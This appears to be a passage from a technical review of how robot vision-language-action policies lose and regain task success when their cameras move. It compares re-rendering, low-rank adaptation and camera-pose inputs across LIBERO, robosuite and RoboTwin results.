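Heo and colleagues ran the wrist tests only on the Long suite, with the third-person camera in its training pose. The percentages are consistent with 500 attempts each, which would give a standard error of about 2 points at most.

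| Policy, wrist camera moved | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 40.8% | 39.8% | 5.2% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned on varied wrist poses | 84.0% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| GeoAwareVLA | 1.6% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| π0.5, images redrawn from the training poses | 91.8% | 89.6% | 84.4% |

Fine-tuning on images from 15 other wrist poses prevented most of the performance loss, so the shifted images contain the information the task requires. The ordinary π0.5 had not learned to use that information because its training didn't require it.

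GeoAwareVLA is a VLA that uses the geometry network VGGT as its image encoder. It succeeded in 83% of attempts on the same suite when the third-person camera moved, but it almost always failed when the wrist camera did. Heo and colleagues suggest that its 3D features had become tied to the wrist camera's frame, so moving that camera misaligned them. That would explain the failures, but not why the success rate rose from 1.6% at the smallest shift to 9.0% at a larger one. A larger misalignment ought to do more harm, and the rise is too big to be chance.

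The fix that Heo and colleagues propose, shown in the last row of the table, keeps the policy's weights frozen. A view-synthesis network called LVSM takes both cameras' images and true poses and generates the images the training cameras would have captured. LVSM has 171 million parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5, and generates both views in about 37 milliseconds. This raised the success rate under the large wrist shift from 5.2% to 84.4%, so here too most of the failure came from how the policy interpreted an unfamiliar view.

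In simulation, the correction worked only after Heo and colleagues fine-tuned LVSM on images of 491 simulated scenes, none of which showed LIBERO's own objects. Without that step, π0.5 did worse with the redrawn third-person images than with the uncorrected ones, averaging 33.2% on Long instead of 49.0%. On a physical robot, the original LVSM, trained on indoor videos, was enough to keep success close to its level from the training viewpoint. The method can still fail when the moved camera is far from the training pose and there is no second camera to help, or when something hides a large part of the scene.

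### Orbits of the third-person camera

In the third-person tests, the camera orbits the point where its line of sight meets the table, and its distance from that point also changes. Heo and colleagues give the range as up to 15 cm of translation and 60° of rotation. The 15 cm can only be the change in distance, because at a radius of 1 m, a 60° orbit alone would move the camera 1 m, and even the small 10° orbit would move it about 17 cm. Lyu and colleagues also describe the 15 cm as the change in distance in their later run of the same test.

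The results below are for the Long suite. In the later run, each orbit result comes from 500 attempts, and each result with the camera unmoved from 100.

| Frozen policy | Run | Camera unmoved | Small orbit | Medium orbit | Large orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Heo and colleagues | – | 79.6% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Lyu and colleagues | 91.0% | 80.6% | 9.6% | 11.0% |
| π0.5 | Heo and colleagues | 92.4% | 85.6% | 46.8% | 14.6% |
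| π0.5 | Lyu and colleagues | 91.0% | 86.4% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
| π0 | Lyu and colleagues | 84.0% | 66.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |
| OpenVLA | Lyu and colleagues | 56.0% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the two runs differ by at most one point at every orbit. For π0.5, their averages are close (49.0% and 50.3%), partly because two differences offset each other. The later run was 9 points higher at the medium orbit and 6 points lower at the large one, and each difference is nearly three standard errors. The two groups may have used different weights or instructions for π0.5.

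Success rates fell unevenly as the camera shift grew. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 10 points at the small orbit and another 71 between the small and medium orbits, which left it close to zero. π0.5 declined more slowly at first, then lost 47 points between the medium and large orbits. If it had kept declining at the rate it did over the first 10°, it would have scored about 63% at 60°, but it scored 9%. A test that uses only one size of shift can therefore make a policy look robust or hopeless, depending on whether that shift falls before or after the steep drop. Three sizes show roughly where each policy's steep drop occurs, but not whether there is a sharp threshold.

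The drop is steep partly because the tasks are long. If a task had two equally hard stages, OpenVLA-OFT's fall from 80.6% to 9.6% would correspond to a fall from 90% to 31% per stage. That is still steep, so compounding over stages can't fully explain the drop.

π0's result at the small orbit probably overstates the effect of the camera, because the orbit tests used reworded instructions while the tests with an unmoved camera used the standard ones. Lyu and colleagues also ran the LVSM repair with π0, and it succeeded in 68.4%, 69.6% and 65.6% of attempts at the three orbits. If something like 69% is the best π0 can do with those instructions, the small orbit cost it about 3 points and not 18. The same argument doesn't rescue it at the larger orbits, where it was 50 to 60 points below the repaired scores.

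Results on other suites were quite different. In Heo and colleagues' tests on Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2%, 92.4% and 91.0% at the three orbits, so the change that nearly always made it fail on Long had little effect. π0.5, the more robust of the two on Long, fell from 97.6% to 48.2% on Spatial. On Object, π0.5 again did better, scoring 68.8% at the large orbit compared with 15.4% for OpenVLA-OFT.

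Policies also seem to learn tolerance to new viewpoints for particular tasks rather than as a general skill. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on images from 50 third-person viewpoints, using demonstrations of one, five or all ten Long tasks. With only one task, success from new viewpoints fell on the other nine. In all three cases, success from the original viewpoint declined as fine-tuning continued.

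### What an unmoved wrist camera hides

In the orbit tests, the wrist camera still delivered the kind of image the policy had trained on. In the LIBERO-Plus comparison by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% after the third-person camera moved, while its variant without a wrist image scored 16.8%. That 43-point gap was only 2 points with the camera in its training pose, so a standard benchmark score would not reveal it. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports a similar loss for π0.5, which fell from 91.1% to 16.8% on the LIBERO-Plus camera tasks when the wrist image was masked in both training and testing.

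In the blackout test by Fei and colleagues, mentioned earlier, three models scored 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% when only the wrist image was available. With both images black, success was close to zero.

The running text doesn't match the three black-frame scores to model names, but only five of the ten models have a wrist image, so the three must be among them. With the third-person camera moved, those five scored between 58% and 68%, if π0's score comes from the re-run with a clean prompt. Two of the three models therefore did better with a shifted third-person view than with a black frame. The third, which scored 67.3% with the black frame, may have done slightly worse with the shifted view, by 9 points at most.

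A black frame is a harsh substitute, though, because it is unlike anything in the training data. Lyu and colleagues used the outdated reference picture with the arm's current position drawn in, which looks normal but contains no current information about the objects. The next table compares their results using this picture with Heo and colleagues' results for the large orbit. The wrist camera works normally in both cases.

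| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, large orbit | OpenVLA-OFT, outdated picture | π0.5, large orbit | π0.5, outdated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.0% | 88.3% | 48.2% | 93.4% |
| Object | 15.4% | 12.6% | 68.8% | 98.2% |
| Goal | 68.0% | 70.8% | 48.4% | 78.2% |
| Long | 10.4% | 41.5% | 14.6% | 63.0% |

On three suites, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well after a large orbit as it did with an outdated image that gave no live view of the objects. This suggests that the orbit did so little damage on Spatial because the policy hardly needed the third-person image there. On Long, the policy did clearly worse with the moved camera's image than with the outdated one. π0.5 did worse with the moved camera's image on every suite, by 29 to 48 points, so it acts on a view it can't interpret rather than ignoring it.

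The comparison combines two groups' runs, which may have used different instructions and weights. With the outdated picture, every attempt at a given task also began from the same arrangement of objects, so each of those scores rests on only ten starting arrangements. The close matches for OpenVLA-OFT could therefore be partly luck. The gaps for π0.5 are harder to dismiss because they are large and all in the same direction.

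A camera score from LIBERO-Plus or the orbit tests thus describes a robot with one moved camera and one still in its training position. That score is appropriate when the third-person camera's tripod gets knocked, but it is too optimistic for a robot that has only a third-person camera, and it can't predict the effect of a slipped wrist bracket. Heo and colleagues conclude that π0.5 is more sensitive to its wrist camera, since it averaged 28.6% on Long with that camera moved and 49.0% with the other moved. The averages alone don't establish this because the two sets of shifts have no common scale, but the evidence from blacked-out images also suggests it. In the test mentioned earlier, Cosmos Policy kept most of its success without the third-person image and almost none without the wrist image.

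None of these tests moved both cameras at once, as might happen if someone rebuilt the set-up from photographs. If each shift cut the success rate by the same proportion as it did alone, π0.5's success rate on Long would be about 38% with both cameras shifted slightly and below 1% with both shifted far. The real figures could well be lower, because neither camera would give the policy a familiar view.

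## One-demonstration adaptation of π0.5 to a new viewpoint

Oracle re-rendering and LVSM both restored success by changing the image without changing the policy. The opposite approach keeps the moved camera's image and changes a small part of the network. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this with π0.5 in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025, published at CVPR 2026). They conclude that a viewpoint shift misaligns the vision encoder's output with the rest of the model but leaves the learned motor skill intact.

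Their argument divides a VLA in two. "Spatial modelling" is the job of the vision encoder, which turns each image into visual tokens, vectors that describe patches of the image. "Physical modelling" covers everything after that, namely the language model and the action expert, a smaller network that generates the arm's movements. In symbols,

$$z = f_v(v), \qquad \hat a_t \sim g\big(a_{<t};\,[z;\ell]\big)$$

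where $v$ is the camera input, $f_v$ the encoder, $z$ the visual tokens, $\ell$ the encoded instruction and $g$ the decoder that produces the next action. If a viewpoint shift only distorts $z$, then correcting $z$ should restore the policy without any change to $g$.

Before any correction, π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of attempts on the four LIBERO suites with the third-person camera moved. It succeeded in 96.2% under new lighting, 96.0% with new background textures and 93.5% with image noise. Moving the camera was therefore by far the most damaging of these visual changes for this newer VLA too, although the camera shift was large.

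### A scale and shift, and a low-rank update

The smaller of the two corrections, Feature Token Modulation, stretches and offsets the visual tokens:

$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$$

Each row of $F$ is one token of 2,048 numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training adjusts only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which have 2,048 entries each, so the correction has about 4,000 parameters. The same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply to every token, wherever its patch lies in the image, so the correction can't move an object's description from one patch to another, which an image warp can do.

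Feature Linear Adaptation instead changes the encoder itself, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a large network. A layer of the encoder multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, full fine-tuning would adjust a million weights. LoRA at rank 16 adjusts only 32,000, but its update can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. LoRA trains 4.7 million parameters when applied to the encoder's linear layers at this rank.

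For comparison, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 with LoRA in the language model and the action expert, and they report 467 million trained parameters. LoRA at the ranks they list would add only a few tens of millions. They probably trained another part of the model in full, perhaps the vision encoder, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of changing the decoder alone.

| π0.5, third-person camera moved | Trained parameters | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
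|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | – | – | – | 48.5% |
| Scale and shift | 4 thousand | 95.4% | 95.5% | 87.7% | 70.0% | 87.1% |
| Low-rank encoder update | 4.7 million | 96.5% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 77.5% | 90.8% |
| Standard LoRA baseline | 467 million | 97.2% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 77.1% | 90.3% |

With 50 attempts at each of 40 tasks, an average near 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the last two rows are practically equal. The scale and shift does slightly worse, mostly on Long. Rank also makes little difference between 8 and 64, where the conference supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* reports 90.6% to 91.2%. At rank 16, the encoder update also raised OpenVLA-OFT from 50.3% to 88.0% and π0 from 49.5% to 84.0%.

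### The shifts and the demonstrations

Li and colleagues tested small, medium and large viewpoint shifts but don't state their sizes, which can probably be inferred from two later studies that used the same labels. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Arithmetic*, re-implemented the encoder update and reached 91.6%, close to the published 90.8%. Kim, Kim and Gong (2026), in *VLA-ZO*, followed the camera settings of Kang and colleagues and list the offsets. These work out at 32 cm, 75 cm and 1.57 m, so even the small shift is far larger than a bump to the camera would cause. After each move, the camera turns back towards the centre of the scene. Unadapted π0.5 averaged 48.3% in their tests and 48.5% in the original ones, so the shifts are probably the same.

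"One-shot" here means one demonstration per task, so the full benchmark needs 40 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues used five, each 98 to 336 steps long. They took these from the existing LIBERO data and re-rendered the images from the moved camera, keeping the original actions.

On a physical robot, Li and colleagues adapted π0.5 to a new viewpoint with a single demonstration and 750 training steps. They report "consistent success across all five tasks", including stacking blocks and pressing a small button. They don't report the number of attempts, the success rates or how the unadapted policy performed, so the trials show that the adapted policy can work but not how much the adaptation helped.

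### Could the demonstration have taught the task?

One argument that the skill was intact is that success nearly doubled when training could change only the visual tokens, with the decoder $g$ frozen. The 4,000 trained numbers seem far too few to hold the movements for 40 tasks, so those movements must already have been in the network.

That much is convincing, but it doesn't show what the correction did. Each task in the test had its own demonstration from the new viewpoint, and objects in LIBERO start within a few centimetres of fixed positions. The correction could have succeeded by linking the new view of each scene to a movement the policy had memorised, without restoring any general ability to estimate positions from the new camera.

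As a control, Kang and colleagues gave the policy only five demonstrations, one for each of five scenes, and tested it on all 40 tasks. They repeated the experiment with three different sets of demonstrated tasks.

| π0.5 | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 88.3% | 63.9% | 11.3% | 54.5% |
| Encoder update, 40 demonstrations | 96.0% | 90.8% | 87.9% | 91.6% |
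| Encoder update, 5 demonstrations | 92.2% | 76.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights fine-tuned, 5 demonstrations | 43.4% | 33.3% | 17.8% | 31.5% |

The encoder update clearly helps with tasks that nobody demonstrated from the new viewpoint, so the gain can't come only from relearning individual tasks. Under the large shift, even if adaptation had raised success on the five demonstrated tasks from 0% to 100%, success on the other 35 would still have risen from about 13% to about 48%.

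But the large-shift score was 34 points lower with five demonstrations than with 40. Some of the published recovery therefore depends on having a demonstration of the tested task or on having more data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Fine-tuning all the weights, which lets the policy learn the demonstrated task as well as the new viewpoint, reduced average success to 31.5%, well below that of the unadapted policy. Kang and colleagues compared the weight changes from different runs and found that they depended much more on which task the demonstration showed than on which camera recorded it. Restricting the update to the encoder evidently prevents much of this drop in success.

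The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* provides weaker evidence that the policy was not copying the demonstrated motion. The encoder update still reached 90.7% when the demonstrations contained awkward grasps and late alignments. Copying these flaws should have hurt performance, although they were minor.

### Correcting the view or ignoring it

Another explanation is that the adapted policy mostly learned to disregard the third-person camera. The wrist camera hadn't moved, and Lyu and colleagues had found that π0.5 does well with an outdated third-person picture that contains no live view of the objects. Their results for that picture are close to those of the adapted policies:

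| π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated picture, no adaptation | 93.4% | 98.2% | 78.2% | 63.0% | 83.2% |
| Moved camera, scale and shift | 95.4% | 95.5% | 87.7% | 70.0% | 87.1% |
| Moved camera, low-rank encoder update | 96.5% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 77.5% | 90.8% |

On average, the scale and shift is only 4 points ahead of a policy that can't see the objects through its third-person camera. Up to 35 of the 39 points it recovered could therefore have come from the moved camera no longer misleading the policy. On Spatial and Object, these figures don't show that either correction made the new view useful. On Goal and Long, the encoder update is 14 points ahead of that policy, so it probably uses the live view.

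The comparison is rough because the runs come from different groups and the outdated picture still showed the arm's current position. Blacking out the third-person image after adaptation would be a direct test, but none of the three studies reports doing this.

### Where the fault lies

Li and colleagues say the skill survived the viewpoint change, which oracle re-rendering also supports without any new demonstrations. They also place the fault in the encoder, because correcting its output works. This inference is weak, since a mismatch between the encoder and decoder can be fixed on either side. If a new viewpoint doubled the magnitude of every token, halving it would solve the problem, but so would adapting the decoder to larger tokens.

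Kim and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only a small LoRA update in the action expert, using five demonstrations. Success across the three shifts rose from 48.3% to 58.2%, compared with 56.6% for an encoder update trained the same way. The difference between the two updates is small enough to be due to chance, so the action-expert update helped about as much as the encoder update, even though it left the visual tokens unchanged.

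But both updates were poorly trained. Kim and colleagues wanted a method that runs on a robot's own computer, so instead of computing gradients, they estimated each training step by nudging the parameters at random and comparing the losses. In tests by Kang and colleagues, which also used five demonstrations, the encoder update reached 74.3% with ordinary gradients. It is unknown whether an update to the action expert would do as well with gradients.

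Updating the whole model can work better than updating only the encoder, if training doesn't overwrite what the model learned for other tasks. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 twice on the same task, once with a demonstration from the new viewpoint and once with one from the old viewpoint. They subtracted the old-viewpoint weight changes from the new-viewpoint ones, which removes much of what is specific to the task, then filtered and scaled the remainder and added it to the original policy. The resulting policy averaged 79.1% success with five demonstrations, 5 points more than the encoder update, and 64.4% at the large shift, 10 points more.

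Given one demonstration of cube stacking from the new viewpoint, the subtraction method succeeded in 49 of 60 attempts across five tasks on a physical arm. The encoder update succeeded in 33 and the unadapted policy in 26, but the difference between these two could be chance. On cube stacking, the encoder update and the unadapted policy each succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts.

A fault in the connection between vision and action explains these results better than a fault in the encoder alone. But the results don't rule out the possibility that the policy lacks information about camera geometry, because a correction fitted to one new camera could store that camera's pose in the weights.

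### What the proof assumes

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why small corrections suffice. It rests on three assumptions:

- Small changes in the visual tokens cause only limited changes in the policy's actions.
- The right actions are the same from both viewpoints, and all of the loss comes from drift in the tokens.
- A scale and shift, or a low-rank change, can bring the new tokens close to the old ones.

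The second assumption, that all the loss comes from the tokens, already implies that the decoder is intact, so the proof can't count as evidence for that.

The theorem about the scale and shift also doesn't ensure that the corrected tokens keep any information about the image. Let $z_s^\star$ be the average token over images from the training camera. The theorem shows that if the corrected tokens are within a root-mean-square distance $\epsilon$ of $z_s^\star$, the policy's actions differ from those it would take for $z_s^\star$ by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ measures how sensitive the decoder is. But setting $\gamma = -1$ and $\beta = z_s^\star$ makes every corrected token equal to $z_s^\star$, which gives $\epsilon = 0$ even though the tokens no longer depend on the image. A useful guarantee would have to compare the two cameras' tokens for the same scene at the same moment.

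Li and colleagues plot the tokens in two dimensions with t-SNE as evidence that they realign. Tokens from the new camera form a separate cluster before adaptation and lie beside the training cluster afterwards. However, distances between clusters in t-SNE plots are unreliable, and adjacent clusters don't show that the same scene produces matching tokens from both viewpoints.

### One viewpoint or several

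All the adapted policies described here were tested at viewpoints for which they had demonstrations. Li and colleagues don't say whether they fitted a separate correction for each of the three shifts. They compare their method with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that they describe as fine-tuned on the many viewpoints of LIBERO-Plus. That model averaged 65.2%, but it had no demonstrations from the exact test viewpoints.

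Kang and colleagues merged the weight changes for the three viewpoint shifts into a single model, which averaged 75.7% with the best merging method, compared with 79.1% for three separate models. One set of weights can therefore handle several known viewpoints with a small drop in performance. These studies did not test whether the merged model would help at a fourth viewpoint with no demonstration, as when someone has just knocked a robot's camera.

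## Giving the policy the camera's position

The corrections that Li and colleagues fitted may have stored the new camera's pose in the policy's weights. A more direct approach is to give the policy that pose as an input. If policies fail after a viewpoint shift because they lack information about the camera's pose, providing it should reverse most of the drop in success rate.

Giving the policy the camera's pose can only work if the training data contains more than one viewpoint. A policy trained from a single camera would receive the same pose with every demonstration, so it couldn't learn what a different pose means. All the experiments in this section include varied viewpoints at some stage of training, unlike the usual LIBERO fine-tuning.

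### A 3D line for every pixel

Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, convert the camera's pose into a map with the same height and width as the image. Each pixel shows some point on a line that starts at the camera, and the map describes that line with six numbers, its Plücker coordinates $(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{m})$:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{R^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{x}}{\lVert R^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf{x}\rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{m} = \mathbf{C}\times\mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{C} = -R^{\top}\mathbf{t}$$

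Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the pixel position with a 1 appended, $K$ is the camera matrix, $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ are the rotation and translation in the extrinsics, and $\mathbf{C}$ is the camera's centre. $\mathbf{d}$ gives the line's direction, and the moment $\mathbf{m}$ fixes the line's position. The length of $\mathbf{m}$ is the line's distance from the origin. Replacing $\mathbf{C}$ with any other point on the line would give the same moment, because moving a distance $s$ along the line adds $s\,\mathbf{d}\times\mathbf{d}$, which is zero.

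Sliding the camera without turning it changes only the moments, while turning it in place also changes the directions $\mathbf{d}$. The map therefore distinguishes the two movements, but it contains no information about the scene. An object could lie anywhere along its line, so the policy still has to judge distance from the image.

Jiang and colleagues tested three policies. Diffusion Policy trains its image encoder from scratch, so it takes the six numbers at each pixel as extra input alongside the three colour values. ACT and SmolVLA (a small VLA) start from pretrained encoders, so a small convolutional network processes the map separately, and its output is combined with the image features.

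How the camera pose is encoded matters a lot. When Jiang and colleagues gave the policy the extrinsics as a single token instead, they saw no benefit, although the token contains the same pose. The policy apparently could not learn from the demonstrations how to work out a separate line for each pixel from one matrix. A later method, *PAIR* (2026), also adds Plücker rays to pretrained image encoders, and uses the robot's joint readings to train the combined representation.

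### Six tasks seen from many cameras

The benchmark has three tasks from the robosuite simulator (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg) and three from ManiSkill (pushing an object, standing one upright and rolling a ball). Camera positions cover a 180° range around the scene and elevations from 30° to 60°. There is no wrist camera, so the policy can't rely on a view unaffected by the camera shift, as the LIBERO policies could.

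Each task has two versions. In the fixed version, the robot always stands in the same place relative to the table and floor. The randomized version varies the robot's position and orientation on the table, and the table's on the floor. The results below are for the randomized version:

| Task | ACT | ACT with rays | Diffusion Policy | Diffusion Policy with rays | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
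| Lift | 33.6% | 60.6% | 29.1% | 51.1% | 19.6% | 54.4% |
| Can | 26.7% | 30.9% | 23.1% | 39.3% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Square nut | 10.8% | 18.7% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Push | 29.9% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 30.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Lift upright | 22.9% | 34.6% | 9.5% | 20.7% | 23.6% | 33.4% |
| Roll ball | 28.7% | 29.7% | 19.9% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 30.4% |
| Mean | 25.4% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 27.9% | 31.3% | 43.1% |

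The policy given the camera's pose scores higher in all 18 comparisons, with a mean gain of 10 to 12 points. Each score comes from 1,500 attempts (500 for SmolVLA), but these repeat the same 50 combinations of starting position and camera pose. Gains of a few points on single tasks could therefore be chance, but the gains of 22 to 35 points on Lift are too large to be chance.

Success remains low even with the rays. The tasks are feasible, since replaying the recorded actions succeeds more than 99% of the time. Jiang and colleagues note that some camera positions give a poor or ambiguous view. They don't report how the same policies perform with one fixed camera in both training and testing, so we can't tell what share of the performance lost to viewpoint changes the rays recovered.

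### The background as a clue to camera pose

A policy without the rays can still infer the camera's pose if the image contains enough cues. In the fixed version, it can use the table's edges, because they show the camera's pose relative to the table and the robot's place on the table never changes. When the robot's position varies, the edges no longer show the camera's pose relative to the robot.

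Jiang and colleagues conclude that policies infer camera pose from static backgrounds, and that this shortcut fails when the layout changes. Their evidence comes from ACT, which gained from the rays in both versions but more in the randomized one, as we'd expect if the background had been supplying part of the same information. This result also fits Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that LIBERO policies sometimes depend on blank stretches of table.

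The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment compares success rates and doesn't examine the network for an internal estimate of camera pose. It also seems to train and test each policy within one version of the task. If so, it shows how well a policy learns without the background cue, but not how well a policy that has learned to use the cue performs after losing it. Moving a working robot to another table is closer to the second case.

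Randomizing the layout doesn't remove all information about the camera either. Whenever the arm is in view, its appearance and the joint readings together constrain the camera's pose. The policies without rays evidently didn't make full use of this, so the pose was often available to them but hard to extract. In some views the robot may be barely visible, and then the information is missing.

In tests on a physical arm, Jiang and colleagues covered the background with green cloth to remove the same cues. Adding the rays improved both ACT and Diffusion Policy on all three tasks, with 21 attempts per setting.

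### Cropping, actions and the number of views

Random cropping helped on all three robosuite tasks. Jiang and colleagues crop the image and the ray map together, so every remaining pixel keeps its correct ray. Without cropping, the map almost uniquely identifies each training camera, so a policy can memorise what to do for each one and may then generalise worse than a policy that sees only images. Cropping makes each camera look like many slightly different ones, so they are harder to memorise.

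Jiang and colleagues also compared four action formats by converting the same demonstrations into each. Policies did best when they predicted a change in the gripper's pose, and noticeably worse when they predicted its absolute pose or absolute joint angles. Adding the rays improved performance with all four formats.

Geometry explains much of this. The policy needs the camera's full extrinsics (its position and orientation) to output an object's absolute position, and a 10° error in orientation shifts the estimated position of an object 1 m away by about 18 cm. The policy needs only the camera's orientation to output the direction of a short step, and the same 10° error moves the end of a 4 cm step by 0.7 cm. It can then use a new image to correct its motion.

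The last of these experiments varied the number of training cameras on one robosuite task. Without the rays, the policy needed several times as many cameras to reach the same success rate. With even more cameras, the advantage of the rays became small but did not disappear. Varied views can therefore largely replace an explicit camera pose, but they require more data.

### Predicting actions in the camera's frame

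Zhang and colleagues take a different route with OC-VLA, which they presented at the AAAI conference. They leave the policy's input alone and change the actions that it learns to predict. In the notation of the first section, the base-frame action is $A = P_2P_1^{-1}$ and the camera sees the gripper at $TP_1$ and $TP_2$. The same action in the camera's frame is therefore

$$A_{\text{cam}} = (TP_2)(TP_1)^{-1} = T\,P_2P_1^{-1}\,T^{-1} = T A T^{-1}$$

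During training, the system converts each recorded action to $A_{\text{cam}}$ using that camera's extrinsics. At deployment, it converts each predicted action back with $A = T^{-1}A_{\text{cam}}T$ before sending it to the robot.

Suppose the gripper has to move 4 cm away from the robot's base. It moves towards a camera opposite the robot, but across the image from a camera at the side. In the base frame, both images have the same label, so the policy needs $T$ to connect each image with it. In the camera's frame, the labels are "towards the camera" and "across the image", which match the motion in each view. The calculation that uses $T$ now happens outside the network instead of in the policy.

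Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label using a model with 334 million parameters that takes one third-person image and no wrist image as input. In simulation, they trained it from scratch on five ManiSkill2 tasks, with cameras drawn from a pool of 300,000 viewpoints. For the physical robot, they pretrained it on DROID and then fine-tuned it with ten demonstrations per task.

| Test | Attempts | Robot frame | Camera frame | Gain |
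|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, continuous actions | 500 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 8.0 |
| Simulation, discrete actions | 500 | 38.6% | 52.4% | 13.8 |
| Real robot, training camera | 150 | 58.0% | 68.0% | 10.0 |
| Real robot, unseen camera nearby | 150 | 41.3% | 54.0% | 12.7 |
| Real robot, slightly varied camera, 8 tasks | 80 | 61.3% | 73.8% | 12.5 |

The camera frame was better in every test, but on the real robot, most of its advantage was already present with the camera in its training pose. With the unseen camera, the robot-frame policy dropped 16.7 points and the camera-frame policy dropped 14.0. The 2.7-point difference between those drops has a standard error of about 8 points. The new labels probably made the tasks easier to learn, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest, but these trials give little evidence that the labels made the policy more robust to a new viewpoint.

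With the same unseen camera, OpenVLA-OFT lost 21 points and π0 lost 16. A frame mismatch can't explain the 14 points that the camera-frame policy lost, because the system converted its actions with the new camera's extrinsics. But the image was still unfamiliar, and matching the frames doesn't correct errors the policy makes in interpreting the image.

### G³VLA: 16 training views and 8 new ones

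*G3VLA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds camera information to the visual tokens of π0. It gives the model the viewing direction of each image patch within its own camera, and uses the camera extrinsics to relate patches in the third-person image to patches in the wrist image.

Peng and colleagues re-rendered the 500 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, each from one of 16 viewpoints, and trained both π0 and G³VLA on them. On those 16 viewpoints, G³VLA succeeded in 89.1% of attempts and π0 in 86.1%, a difference of 3.0 points. On eight held-out viewpoints, the rates were 87.0% and 80.6%, a difference of 6.4 points. Success rates on the held-out viewpoints were 5.5 points lower for π0 and 2.1 points lower for G³VLA than on the training viewpoints.

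G³VLA improved success rates at all eight held-out viewpoints, but the size of the gain varied widely. Success rose from 78.4% to 89.4% with the camera 110° to the left, but only from 88.5% to 89.2% with it 110° to the right.

Plain π0 is the more surprising result. After training on 16 viewpoints, it succeeded in over 80% of attempts from cameras it had never seen, without receiving any camera pose. Its score on the ordinary Goal suite, with training and testing from the standard camera, was 87.4%. That leaves only about 7 points for camera information to recover. (The wrist camera helps here too.)

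Even the 6.4 points may not all come from camera information. G³VLA also has extra layers and learns from 3D targets that another network generates, neither of which π0 has. To separate these effects, Peng and colleagues kept the whole method and changed only the calibration it received:

| Calibration supplied, four LIBERO suites | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no calibration | 84.6% | 95.9% |
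| Correct | 87.0% | 97.0% |
| Slightly wrong | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Random during testing only | 79.2% | 90.6% |
| Random during training and testing | 83.8% | 94.6% |

With correct calibration, π0 scored 3.2 points higher and π0.5 scored 2.4 points higher than with random calibration throughout. Peng and colleagues take this as proof that the gains come from real geometry and not from the larger network. But both policies scored below the originals when given random calibration, which suggests that random numbers can also do harm, so the benefit of correct calibration could be smaller than these differences. The controls also used LIBERO's standard camera set-up, so they don't show how much of the gain on new viewpoints depends on knowing the camera's pose.

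In tests on a physical robot from new viewpoints, the method raised scores by 4 to 25 points in every comparison except π0 on a test-tube task, where it made no difference. Each score came from 12 attempts.

### VersaCamVLA: larger shifts and a larger gain

*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger effect. A separate network summarises images from any number of cameras, together with their Plücker rays, in a fixed number of "scene tokens". π0.5 receives these tokens in addition to its usual images. The tests cover 16 two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, with four camera views and 100 attempts per task. The cameras orbit the workspace and also change in distance and pitch.

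| Camera orbit | π0.5 | VersaCamVLA | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (training poses) | 48.88% | 53.44% | 4.6 |
| Up to 30° | 43.38% | 53.25% | 9.9 |
| 30° to 60° | 34.13% | 52.13% | 18.0 |
| 60° to 90° | 30.06% | 53.38% | 23.3 |

π0.5 lost 19 points at the largest orbits, and VersaCamVLA lost essentially nothing. Averaged over orbits of all sizes, the losses for π0.5 were concentrated in tasks that need precise placement. Its success at stacking three blocks fell from 43% to 5%, while opening a laptop fell only from 90% to 82%.

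This is the strongest result for a method that uses camera pose, but it doesn't isolate the pose's contribution. The scene network starts from the view-synthesis model LVSM and then trains on eight camera views of each RoboTwin scene, learning to predict the other cameras' images. The π0.5 baseline has no such network and trains on only four views. A fair test would give the same scene network wrong or missing poses after the cameras move. Without that test, the 23-point gap at the largest orbits could come from the camera poses, the extra views, the view-synthesis training or a mixture.

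### How much missing information explains

Jiang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because the rays are the only major difference between their paired policies. The mean gain of 10 to 12 points is large relative to the starting success rates of 17 to 31%. Not knowing the camera's pose is clearly a substantial part of the problem for a policy that trains on many cameras and has neither a wrist image nor a stable background.

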